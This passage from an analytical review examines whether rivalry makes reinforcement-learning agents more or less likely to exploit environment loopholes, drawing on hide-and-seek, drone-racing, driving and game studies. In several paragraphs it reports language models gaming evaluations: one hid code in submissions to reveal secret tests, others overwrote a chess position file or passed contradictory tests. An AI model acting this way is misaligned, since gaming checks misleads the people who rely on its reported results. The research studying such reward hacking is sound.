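A more recent study from Electronic Arts, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), searched directly for winning exploits, without using curiosity. It trained a forward to score against the goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The goalkeeper was a frozen opponent, controlled by the game's own program, which did not learn. The forward could use only the controls available to a human player. The developers could consider a reliable way to beat the goalkeeper a defect in the game, although by the definition used earlier it is partly a weakness in an opponent's play.

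The researchers first trained 20 agents separately, from different random starting points. Nine learned a quick shot from the left side of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand from the right. The researchers then trained agents one after another. Whenever an agent settled on a way of scoring, later agents got no reward for the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Ten rounds produced ten ways of scoring, including the original two. In the first trial of the method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Some agents scored without taking a shot, which the researchers had not allowed for when they wrote the software that recorded each strategy.

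The method eventually found few new strategies that worked. In the longer of the two runs, which lasted 30 rounds, only three of the last eleven rounds produced a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. The total also depends on counting a new type of shot as a new strategy. The researchers would expect to find fewer strategies if the position of the shot had to differ.

This study offers evidence for both sides. A programmer's rule made each known exploit worthless, as an adapting opponent would otherwise have done, so agents can find even many kinds of exploit without a rival. But the study also counts against the idea that a strong optimizer will find every exploit with enough practice. Twenty separate searches on an unchanging task found two patterns between them, and there is little reason to expect that another twenty would have done much better. The agents found more only when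 the payoffs changed, and according to the first view, an adapting opponent causes such changes.

### When ordinary success is blocked

A simpler explanation for many exploits is that the agent had no better option. If so, an opponent matters only because it keeps the agent from succeeding in the ordinary way, and a fixed obstacle would have the same effect.

Some older experiments fit this closely because the researchers had removed the usual solution themselves. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, without capacitors, which normally set the timing in such a circuit. They scored each circuit on whether it produced any output, how close that was to the target frequency, and how steady it was. As Dharna and colleagues recount, one circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio, using the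 tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers that were stable enough over the two-millisecond test.

In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that the robot could only push a box. Their search program found that hitting the box in a certain way forced the gripper open and made it close around the box. The obstacle in each case was fixed, so an opponent's adaptation can't explain the loopholes.

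Blocked success can't explain every exploit, though. Nothing stopped Sims's creatures from swimming properly or the Q\*bert agent from playing the second level, but the exploits scored higher. In the payoff formula, a loophole becomes worthwhile if ordinary play scores low enough or the loophole scores high enough, and either can happen in a fixed task.

Language models provide the most recent evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden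 source code that spelled out the expected answer.

The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of the three a robust measure of the model's ability.

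The last interval is very wide partly because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. We would expect this if the model cheats mainly on tasks where it can't succeed honestly. But METR's post does not compare cheating rates on easy and hard tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. METR also thinks the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

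Two studies from 2025 more directly prevented models from succeeding honestly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues told language models to beat Stockfish, a far stronger chess engine, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models overwrote the file that stored the position. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tried to hack the game unprompted, whereas the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so every pass counted as cheating, and leading models often passed.

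The chess result for the two older models comes close to a direct test of blocked success. The models' behaviour changed when only the information about their chances changed. The opponent was the same in both conditions and did not learn. This suggests that an adapting opponent is unnecessary once an agent has reason to think honest play is hopeless. The coding study is less informative. It shows that models cheat when they can't succeed in any other way, but a full test would also have to count how often they cheat on the same tasks with the contradiction removed.

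These results are hard to apply to the question of competition for two reasons. First, the models did not learn their exploits by practising the task, as a hide-and-seek agent does. They already had general knowledge of files, tests and software, so the studies mostly show whether a model will use a loophole and provide less evidence about what kind of training leads to its discovery. Second, it is uncertain whether the models count as solitary learners. METR's post does not cover how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it used self-play. If it did, some of the model's skill at finding loopholes could have come from competition.

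### What a list of cases can't show

The cases without a rival show that competition isn't necessary for finding loopholes, but they don't show whether it makes finding them more likely. To learn that, we need to compare how often agents find loopholes with and without rivals. Similarly, some people who have never smoked get lung cancer, but measuring how much smoking raises the risk requires comparing the rates among smokers and nonsmokers.

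It is tempting to estimate such rates from the published collections, where exploits by solitary agents are easy to find. The number of cases in a collection, however, is the product of three things:

cases in print = training runs × share of runs with a loophole × share of those that get reported

A collection of anecdotes shows how many loopholes were reported, but not how many runs of each kind took place or how often researchers report the loopholes they see. The same counts can therefore fit opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection contains 20 solitary cases and 5 competitive ones. If researchers have carried out 100 times as many solitary runs and report both kinds of case equally often, a competitive run is 25 times as likely to reveal a loophole. If they have carried out only twice as many solitary runs, and are five times as likely to report a competitive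 case because it makes a better video, a competitive run is only a tenth as likely to reveal one.

Neither collection is a representative sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists in their field and chose a "greatest hits" selection of 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They note that most such results are never published, because researchers see them as bugs to fix before the real experiment can begin. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, because they were surprising. Both collections are therefore less likely to include an exploit that everyone expected, even if it was common.

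At least one study has tried to count cases instead. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They use "reward hacking" to cover flawed rewards as well as environment loopholes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. Among these, 78.4% of the episodes that the software flagged were real cases, and it caught 81.7% of all real cases. The other 13,091 episodes had no human labels, so the researchers counted an episode as a hack if at least three of their six automatic detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular, since it judges the detectors against their own output.

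An overall rate of reward hacking would also partly reflect the choice of environments, since three of the 15 were built specifically to provoke it. The rest are mostly standard Atari games, simulated walking robots and simple grid mazes in which one agent learns alone. Even with perfect labels, the study would give a rate only for agents training alone, with no competitive rate for comparison.

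## The case that rivalry can discourage loopholes

The third view is that an exploit may not last, because the player that loses to it has a reason to learn a counter. Competition may also let designers reward agents mainly for winning, instead of writing detailed rewards for intermediate steps, any of which an agent might collect without doing what the designers wanted.

Nobody seems to have argued for this view as a general claim about loopholes. The evidence comes mostly from researchers who wanted faster drones or safer cars, so its relevance to loopholes has to be inferred.

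### When the loser learns a counter

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other side loses. In the earlier sealed-fort example, the loophole raised the seeker's score by 168 points, so the hiders lost 168 points. They can win all of those points back if they learn to block the loophole. On a fixed task nobody has this incentive, and the loophole keeps raising the agent's score until a person notices it.

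The counter has to be very reliable, though. Suppose again that the hiders seal the fort in 90% of episodes and stand in the open in the rest, and that the seeker must choose its plan in advance. Let c be the share of sealed-fort episodes in which the hiders block the loophole. A blocked attempt costs the seeker nothing, since ordinary play would have failed too. The average payoff of the loophole is then

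0.9 × 168 × (1 − c) − 0.1 × 80 = 143.2 − 151.2c

If the hiders block half the attempts, the seeker still gains about 68 points per episode by trying. The gain falls to zero only when they block about 95%. The hiders responded to box surfing by locking the boxes in place, which can be that reliable because they do it before the seekers can move. A defence that depends on quick reactions probably couldn't block that many attempts. The hiders also have to discover the defence, which may be as hard as discovering the exploit.

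A frozen opponent never learns to counter the agent training against it, so that agent can end up doing poorly against other opponents. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent trained only against a fixed baseline program and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. It then lost by an average of 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent with the same configuration that had trained with self-play. The Core War programs that evolved against one fixed opponent had the same weakness. In both games, the agents seem to have specialized in exploiting a particular opponent's weaknesses. Those weaknesses are not environment loopholes, so the results support the argument only by analogy.

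### Paying for the win

A sparse reward pays only at a few important events, such as the end of a race. A dense reward pays at almost every step for behaviour that the designers expect to lead to success. Drone racing usually relies on a dense reward for progress:

reward at step t = d(t − 1) − d(t)

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate. A drone that moves half a metre closer earns 0.5 points, and one that backs away by half a metre loses 0.5. This helps beginners, which almost never complete a lap but often get a little closer to a gate.

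The progress reward also favours the direct route. Suppose the gate is 4 metres away and the drone must first retreat 1 metre to get round an obstacle. It loses 1 point on the retreat and gains 5 on the way back, for a total of 4, the same as a direct flight. But the loss comes first, and the drone gets the 5 points only if it finds the way round, whereas flying straight at the obstacle earns points immediately. A learner that improves by small changes may never find the way round.

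A reward for winning has fewer parts that can mislead an agent or that it can collect separately. This mainly protects against reward misspecification. It does little about environment loopholes, because an agent that wins through a fault in the physics still earns the full reward. For example, the five-in-a-row program that crashed its rivals had winning as its only objective.

### Four ways to train a racing drone

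In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones in simulation under four conditions: alone or against a rival, each with a dense or a sparse reward. The dense reward was based on progress toward the next gate, and its competitive version also rewarded gaining ground on the opponent.

The sparse reward gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also included small penalties for crashing and for commanding fast rotations. So the reward was not purely for winning. The drones that trained alone with the sparse reward had no opponent, which may be why they flew more slowly.

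The drones flew on two tracks, a figure-eight with five gates and a more complex course with six, each with and without obstacles. Nobody told the drones where the obstacles were, but on the tracks that had them, the drones knew their own position and could learn which places to avoid. The table shows how the drones that trained alone did in 50 simulated runs of three laps on each track.

| Track | Dense reward: average lap | Dense reward: runs completed | Sparse reward: average lap | Sparse reward: runs completed |
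|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | no lap completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | no lap completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

Drones trained with the dense reward were faster on open tracks but useless on tracks with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this failure to the reward's penalty for moving away from a gate.

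They then raced the four kinds of drone against one another in simulation, 50 times per pairing on each track. The drones that had trained against a rival with the sparse reward won 91.17% of their races on average. They beat the lone drones with the dense reward in all 50 races on the open figure-eight and in 42 of 50 on the open complex track, where the dense reward worked best. They won less often in some pairings on the figure-eight, taking 62% of races against the lone drones with the sparse reward and 66% against the competitive drones with the dense one. They often failed to win because an opponent flew into them or behaved erratically in a way they had not met in training.

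Drones trained with competition added to the dense reward often lost more races than drones trained alone with a dense reward, and they still failed on the tracks with obstacles. The researchers suspect that two dense rewards are hard to balance. Neither competition nor a sparse reward was enough by itself to produce good racing.

The most useful finding for the question of loopholes is that a rival made the simpler reward practical. Designers who train a drone alone have a reason to add a reward for progress, since it makes the drone faster on an open track. With a rival, they could leave that reward out and get an even better drone. This removes one thing an agent might game, although the study reports no drone that gamed the progress reward. The drones with the dense reward simply failed to get around the obstacles.

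The same result gives some support to the opposite view. Pasumarti and colleagues think competitive pressure widened the range of behaviour the drones discovered. A wider range helps a drone get round an obstacle, but could also help it find a fault in the simulator.

### From the simulator to real drones

The researchers also flew the policies on real 32-gram quadcopters without further training. They compared lone drones trained with the dense reward and competitive drones trained with the sparse one, in three races of three laps on each track layout. On the figure-eight, average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 metres per second for the lone drones and 0.43 for the competitive ones. Neither kind had crashed in the simulator in these comparisons, but in reality the competitive drones had fewer collisions and failures, and only they completed the figure-eight with obstacles.

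This could be a sign that they depended less on errors in the simulator. A simulator's faults do not exist in the real world, so a policy that exploits them should do worse on hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that two drones each score 100 points in simulation. The first earns all its points by flying well, while the second gets 30 of its points through a fault in the collision code. If everything else transfers perfectly, the first will still score 100 on real hardware and the second will score 70. The controllers that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a learned copy of Doom had an extreme form of this problem.

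But a policy can transfer badly without using any loophole. Real motors may respond more slowly than simulated ones, or the air may slow the drone in ways the simulator leaves out. A drone that keeps a safe distance from the gates will cope better with such differences than one that skims past them, even if neither exploited a loophole. A loophole could also go unnoticed in the comparison if it affected something other than speed or crashes.

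To measure loophole use directly, researchers could plant a known fault in the simulator, train both kinds of drone, and count how often each used it. They could also repair a fault after training and see how far each policy's score fell. Pasumarti and colleagues ran neither test because they were studying racing.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because one kind of drone had both a rival and a sparse reward and the other had neither. Drones with a rival and a dense reward transferred poorly and consistently lost their real races, so the type of reward may have mattered at least as much as the competition. Three races per track are too few to be sure.

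The researchers suggest that the better transfer may come from "adversarial domain randomization", but leave the question to future work. Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that a policy cannot rely on any one setting. A rival that keeps forcing a drone into awkward positions might have a similar effect. If so, it might also discourage exploits that work only from an exact position or speed, though it would do little against those that work from almost anywhere.

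The effect of competition is also hard to isolate in a larger study. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five ways of training drones to race against several competitors. In their main method, each drone trained against its own past versions and a pool of other policies. In simulated races between up to eight copies of the same policy, these drones crashed 23.30% of the time on average, compared with 77.99% for drones that had trained alone. But the drones trained alone could not see their opponents, which probably explains much of the difference.

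The competitive policy transferred well to real drones. In real races between four drones, each completed an average of 90.87% of the course, close to the average of about 90% in simulation. But the real flights did not include any drones that had trained alone, so they cannot show whether competition improved the transfer.

### Loopholes that don't hurt the neighbours

An opponent has a reason to counter an exploit only if the exploit harms it. Simulated driving illustrates this limit because researchers train cars by self-play in traffic where each driver has its own destination and all of them can succeed.

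In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) placed 32 vehicles at a time on a map of Tartu, Estonia, all driven by the same learning policy. The reward had eight parts, including a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. But each stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, and some drivers learned to pass the red light without a penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane.

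The researchers found this habit of driving round the line when they tested the policy in a different driving simulator and watched 110 red-light violations. They attributed about 84% to a difference between the two simulators' rules and the other 16% to the habit. By then the policy had practised among other learners for the equivalent of 57 years of driving without losing it. An oncoming driver has a reason to avoid a collision but gains nothing by making the other car obey the light. Self-play doesn't always lead to this habit, though. An earlier system called Gigaflow ran very few red lights, with apparently very similar lights and penalties.

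To fix this, Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. By the repair test described earlier, the fault is therefore in the reward, though a designer could also fix it by drawing the line across both lanes.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, explain why a simple reward works better in chess than in traffic. Rewarding a win covers everything that matters in chess, but a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely is free to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

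Researchers trained simulated cars by self-play, in which each car drove among copies of itself. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. When the trained cars drove among recordings of human traffic, they caused collisions in 2.1% of cases. The researchers then added a penalty for straying too far from a policy that imitated human drivers. The collision rate fell to 0.7%, even though the imitation policy was based on only 30 minutes of recorded driving. The cars had not learned human driving conventions through self-play because they did not need them to drive among copies of themselves.

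Unrealistic movement can survive for the same reason. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a similarly simple reward in a simulator that moved cars by directly changing their position and heading. Cars that learned from scratch by self-play reached nearly all their destinations but moved less like human drivers than cars that started from human examples and stayed close to them. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play alone is not enough to produce realistic driving with such a simple reward. Unrealistic movement is a loophole only if it helps the car, and even then other drivers have no incentive to counter it unless it gets in their way.

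*DriveZero* (2026), a report from a driving team at the carmaker Xiaomi, compares self-play with single-agent training more directly. In the usual version, the learning policy controlled one car while the surrounding traffic followed fixed rules or replayed recordings. In the self-play version, it also controlled some of the other cars. Self-play made little difference on a standard driving test. The team attributes this to the test, which gives little reward for more natural interaction because the surrounding cars are recordings or simple programs. They chose self-play for the version they put in a small fleet of real cars, but they report no road results for a version without it. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that rivals improve transfer, and it did not include a count of loopholes.

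### Exploits worth copying

Even an opponent harmed by an exploit may do better to copy it than to block it. Suppose a fault in the simulator lets two racing drones take corners faster than real air would allow. If neither drone uses the fault, each wins half the races. If one starts to use it, that drone wins nearly all of them, and the simplest way for the other to catch up is to use the fault too. Each then wins half the races again, but neither can stop using the fault without losing, so competition would have made the exploit permanent.

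Rivals are more likely to share a loophole than to block it in games where both sides have the same job. A hider has little use for a trick that gets a seeker over a wall, so it is better off learning to prevent it. Two racers can use the same tricks, and in self-play they may even share one neural network, so anything one learns is immediately available to the other. Agents that train together can also collude, as the task designer and its partner appeared to do in PAIRED.

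Sisask and colleagues saw a shared flaw of this kind in their early experiments, when cars took sharp curves at speeds that would be impossible on a real road. The cars were not racing, but all of them could benefit from arriving sooner. The researchers stopped this by limiting the friction between tyres and road, so that a car that entered a bend too fast would run wide. Similarly, Geles and colleagues had to model the air that drones push downward, which disturbs any drone flying beneath. Without this model, the drones would have had no reason to learn to avoid one another's wake, however hard they competed.

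When an opponent learns to counter a loophole, the flaw remains in the software. If hiders learn to block a loophole 95% of the time, a seeker may stop using it, but the loophole can work again as soon as the seeker meets hiders that never learned the defence. It may also work again on the original hiders if they forget how to block it once seekers stop trying it.

The real drone races show how narrow a skill learned against one opponent can be. The competitive drones with the sparse reward drew all three races against those with the dense reward, though they should have won easily because their opponents flew badly on real hardware. The weaker drone's erratic flying led the stronger one to crash every time, twice when it already had a clear lead. A defence against a loophole could fail in the same way against an unfamiliar opponent, whereas a repair to the simulator, such as the friction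 limit, works no matter who is playing.

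## Whether the hide-and-seek exploits needed an opponent

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the agents found at least four exploits. They learned to defend against some, and the designers changed the environment to stop others. Some of the exploits would have increased the agents' reward against almost any pursuer or wall, while others did so only after the other team had learned a particular skill, so the two kinds should be considered separately.

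### The game and its six stages

Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a physics engine (software that calculates how objects move and collide). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with fixed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The layout changes between episodes. Each agent is a sphere that moves by applying a force to itself. An agent can grab a nearby object, which moves with the agent until the agent lets go, and it can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

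Each team shares a reward that depends on whether the seekers can see any hider. Agents get no points for touching a box or a ramp. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets a penalty of −10.

The agents learned from scratch by self-play and went through six stages.

| Stage | Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
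| Fort building | about 25 million | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes and lock them |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and climb in |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in |
| Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock every box before they build |

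The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million. The others come from Baker and colleagues, who also give 132 million episodes for ramp defence in a separate test, so all the figures are approximate. They apply only to agents that start with no knowledge. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that agents based on pretrained models were building shelters by round 4 and using ramps by round 10.

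OpenAI ended its blog post about the project with four surprising exploits, which the technology site Packt Hub listed at the time: box surfing, endless running by hiders, and two tricks with ramps. Only box surfing forms a stage of its own.

### Running away behind a shield

The designers left early versions of the arena without a boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The simulated physics was working properly, since an object should move with the agent holding it and block the view, so the loophole came from the missing boundary.

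This exploit required a pursuer, but not one that learned. If the seeker stood still, a hider could just stay behind a box, so running helps only if something follows. Seekers learn to chase in the first stage, and a few lines of code that always steered toward the nearest hider would have posed the same problem. So would a moving camera that a lone agent had to avoid.

The seekers had no good counter to a hider that ran away, because they could not close the gap on a hider that had a head start and ran as fast as they did. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, whereas Packt Hub describes hiders learning the trick only in rare cases. Both accounts can be true if the trick was hard to find but hiders that found it always won.

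The designers stopped it by adding walls and the penalty for leaving. The penalty's effect depends on how often it applies. A hider scores 2 points more per step when hidden than when in view, so a single 10-point penalty would only cancel out five steps of hiding, and a hider that could stay hidden for the rest of the episode would still gain by leaving. If the penalty applies at every step outside, even a perfectly hidden hider scores −9 per step there, compared with −1 for a hider in view inside, so leaving never improves its score.

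In some simplified versions of the finished game, hiders still ran around using boxes as moving shields. This is ordinary play in a bounded arena, because the seekers may be able to get around the shield.

### Two tricks with ramps

The hiders also found a way to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which forced them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The simulator evidently did not always stop a ramp from passing through a wall, although Quanta Magazine described it as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. The fault lay in how the software handles contact between solid objects, and it is hard to defend as a feature.

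Removing a ramp gains the hiders nothing until the seekers can use one, at around 100 million episodes. Even then, the hiders can legitimately lock the ramps far from the fort instead. If a seeker takes 40 steps to climb into the fort by ramp, the invented figure used earlier, hiders who leave the ramps alone score −64, while those who either lock them far away or force them out of the arena score +144. At this point, the exploit therefore gains the hiders nothing over locking the ramps.

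The benefit of removing the ramps, rather than only locking them, rises when the seekers learn to surf, because a surfing seeker climbs onto its box from a locked ramp. If surfing gets a seeker into the fort after 60 steps, hiders who only locked the ramps score −24, while hiders who removed them still score +144. The benefit is then 168, at least until the hiders learn to lock the boxes as well.

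Unlike running away, ramp removal therefore depended on the seekers' skill. But the seekers did not have to be learning at the time, since a frozen team of skilled surfers would have given the hiders the same incentive. Neither OpenAI nor Dharna and colleagues give an episode count for ramp removal, so it is unclear whether the hiders found it in response to climbing, in response to surfing, or by accident.

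The seekers could hardly have stopped the hiders from taking objects outside the arena, since seekers cannot move during the preparation period. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalized both teams for taking objects outside. Such a penalty would remove the incentive to use the trick, but it would not fix the fault in how the simulator handles contact.

The seekers, too, had an exploit: they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, presumably because of how the simulator resolved the collision. This was useful only if they had something to get over. The hiders' forts provided that obstacle from about 25 million episodes onward, but a fixed wall would have worked as well, as it did for the NERO robots that wiggled up walls a person had placed.

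*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) is a closer comparison because it used similar agents and ramps. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained a single agent to reach a box in another room of a maze without doors. The agent had no opponent, though a second program chose some of the layouts it practised on. It learned to climb a wall using a ramp and then balance along the tops of the narrow walls to the box. This was ordinary climbing and not a launch, but it shows that an agent can have a reason to run at walls with ramps even without hiders.

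Where a seeker can walk up the ramp, a launch gains it only 2 points for each step saved. The hiders usually locked ramps far from the fort, which would also have stopped seekers from launching themselves into it, so the hiders probably didn't need a separate defence against launches.

### Surfing on a box

Box surfing depended most on what the other team had already learned. The seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too high to climb any other way. It then grabs the box and applies a force to itself, which moves them both. The seeker rides the box to the fort and jumps in.

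While the ramps are still free, a seeker does better to take one to the fort than to use a slower loophole. In the earlier worked example, the seeker scored 40 points less with the loophole than with a ramp. The ramp defence made the same loophole worth using by removing the ordinary way in, and the seeker then gained 168 points from it.

This supports the view that competition drives agents toward loopholes, but the timing complicates it. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers took roughly another 270 million episodes to find surfing. The hiders no doubt kept improving, but Baker and colleagues report no new strategy from either side in that period, so the seekers faced a nearly fixed problem for most of their search. They might have found surfing about as quickly if the hiders had stopped learning at the end of the fourth stage.

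The earlier stages probably mattered because a surfing seeker has to know how to move objects and climb a ramp, and the seekers learned to climb when ramps were still within reach. Competition may have helped more by leading the seekers to learn these skills in a workable order than by pushing them to find surfing.

The hiders' defence of locking every box only partly worked. Their average reward kept falling even after they learned it. Baker and colleagues attribute this to teams of one or two hiders, which often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. With the invented figures used earlier, a defence has to succeed about 95% of the time before an exploit stops being worthwhile, so surfing probably remained worthwhile against small teams.

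### Whether surfing is a bug

Accounts of box surfing differ on whether it is a bug. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. In a tweet announcing the work, quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI described agents using tools "to break our simulated physics". But its blog post refers to strategies that "we did not know our environment supported", which sounds more like an undocumented feature. Quanta Magazine presents surfing as an innovative use of tools and notes that nothing in the program prohibited climbing on boxes.

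The mechanics favour something in between. Let F be the force the agent applies to itself, m its mass and M the mass of the box. While the agent holds the box, the two move as one object, and if we ignore friction their acceleration is

a = F / (m + M)

A person standing on a real crate cannot move it steadily across the floor like this, because to push herself forward she has to push the crate backward, and the two forces cancel. The game applies a force to the agent without an opposite force on anything else, so nothing cancels it. This makes a visible difference only when the agent is standing on something it is also holding. On the ground, a real body could move the same way by pushing against the floor.

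MuJoCo therefore calculated the motion correctly from the forces it was given. The fault was in a rule the designers wrote, which lets an agent push itself along even when it is not touching the ground. They could have fixed it by switching the force off when the agent is in mid-air or on top of a box. Surfing counts as a loophole if the test is whether the designers regard the behaviour as a defect, because Baker and colleagues list it among "unwanted behaviors" that better environments would avoid. Bowen Baker was less critical in Quanta Magazine, where he said it was exciting when it happened. A designer who mainly wanted to see inventive use of objects might have left the rule alone.

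The classification affects how much we can conclude about competition from the experiment. Box surfing is the only exploit that clearly became worthwhile through several rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. Without it, three exploits remain, of which one needed a pursuer, one needed a wall, and one needed seekers that could use ramps.

### Trapping the seekers

A variant of the game produced a strategy that surprised the researchers as much as the exploits did but used no loophole. In this food-protection game, 50 pellets of food lie in the central part of a walled arena. The seekers get 3 points for each pellet they collect, and the hiders lose the same amount. Three hiders can use seven long boxes to stop two seekers. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move in the first 100, and they cannot move in the last 60.

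The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders learned to use two boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

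All of this follows from rules that worked as written. Agents are solid, solid things can push one another, and the seekers cannot move during preparation. The researchers presented the result as evidence that self-play can produce complex behaviour, not as a fault to repair.

The hiders' strategy needed an opponent to trap, but it would have worked just as well against a simple program that walked to the nearest pellet, because the hiders act before the seekers can do anything.

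The researchers also changed the rules to see whether the strategy would still appear. Originally the hiders lost points for going close to the walls, but only after the preparation period. When this penalty was removed, the trap appeared after half as much training, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the trap took twice as much training, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a long box. This is a reason for caution about fixing exploits with penalties, since penalizing one route to a strategy may only delay it.

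### Curious agents in the same arena

The novelty-seeking agents that Baker and colleagues compared with their players trained in the same arena, but had no hiding or seeking to do.

In count-based exploration, the software keeps a count N(S) of visits to each state S and pays the agent

reward = 0.1 / √N(S)

The first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers choose what counts as a state, and they tried three descriptions. The simplest recorded only the boxes' positions on the floor. The next added the boxes' rotation and velocity. The fullest used everything that hide-and-seek players observe, with one to three agents in the arena.

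The researchers also tried random network distillation, which rewards novelty without explicitly counting visits to each state. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list from the states the agent has visited. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar states, so the prediction error serves as the novelty reward.

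The researchers restricted the starting positions of agents and objects to a quarter of the arena. In the normal game these positions are random, so agents see new states without exploring. In three training runs for each method, the researchers then measured how far agents and boxes moved during an episode, as a rough indicator of meaningful interaction.

The agents may have moved boxes so much less under the fuller descriptions because those descriptions allow far more states. The software divided each measurement into 30 bins, so a box's position on the floor has 30 × 30 = 900 possible values. Three more measurements would raise that to 24.3 million. With so many states, small changes keep producing new ones, so an agent has little reason to carry a box across the arena. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting under the fullest description.

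The researchers compared the curious agents with the hide-and-seek agents mostly by watching what they did. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the curious ones moved objects around without obvious purpose. The researchers also trained both kinds of agent further on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the curious agents and untrained networks on three of them, such as putting boxes on marked sites. The curious agents did better on a task that involved counting objects.

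This is reasonable evidence that competition led to more useful behaviour than these novelty rewards did, but movement is a poor measure of how often the agents found loopholes. A curious agent would have raised the figures for both agent and box movement whether it surfed across the arena or carried a box in the normal way. Some of the curious agents also could not have surfed, because an agent needs a ramp to get onto a box. For four of the five follow-up tasks, the researchers had trained the curious agents in an arena without ramps.

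A novelty reward might even have been better at exposing some faults. A hider has a reason to force a ramp through a wall only if a seeker might use the ramp. An agent rewarded for new box positions would gain immediately from getting a box through the wall, if the software counted positions outside the arena as new.

### The missing controls

Researchers would have to train the seekers against hiders with a fixed policy to find out whether discovering surfing required an adapting opponent. The closest existing test concerns ordinary ramp use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, reproduced this behaviour with a success rate above 90% on a single desktop computer. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used the same stage of the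 game, with one hider that followed a fixed policy and one seeker that learned to use a ramp to get into a room. Both studies began training mostly on easy cases, in which the ramp was already against the wall and the agents were next to it.

So seekers can learn to use ramps against an opponent that never changes, if a researcher raises the difficulty gradually. This weakens the claim that they need an adapting opponent to learn ramp use. It provides little evidence about whether surfing requires one, because the seeker had a usable ramp and didn't need a more unusual strategy.

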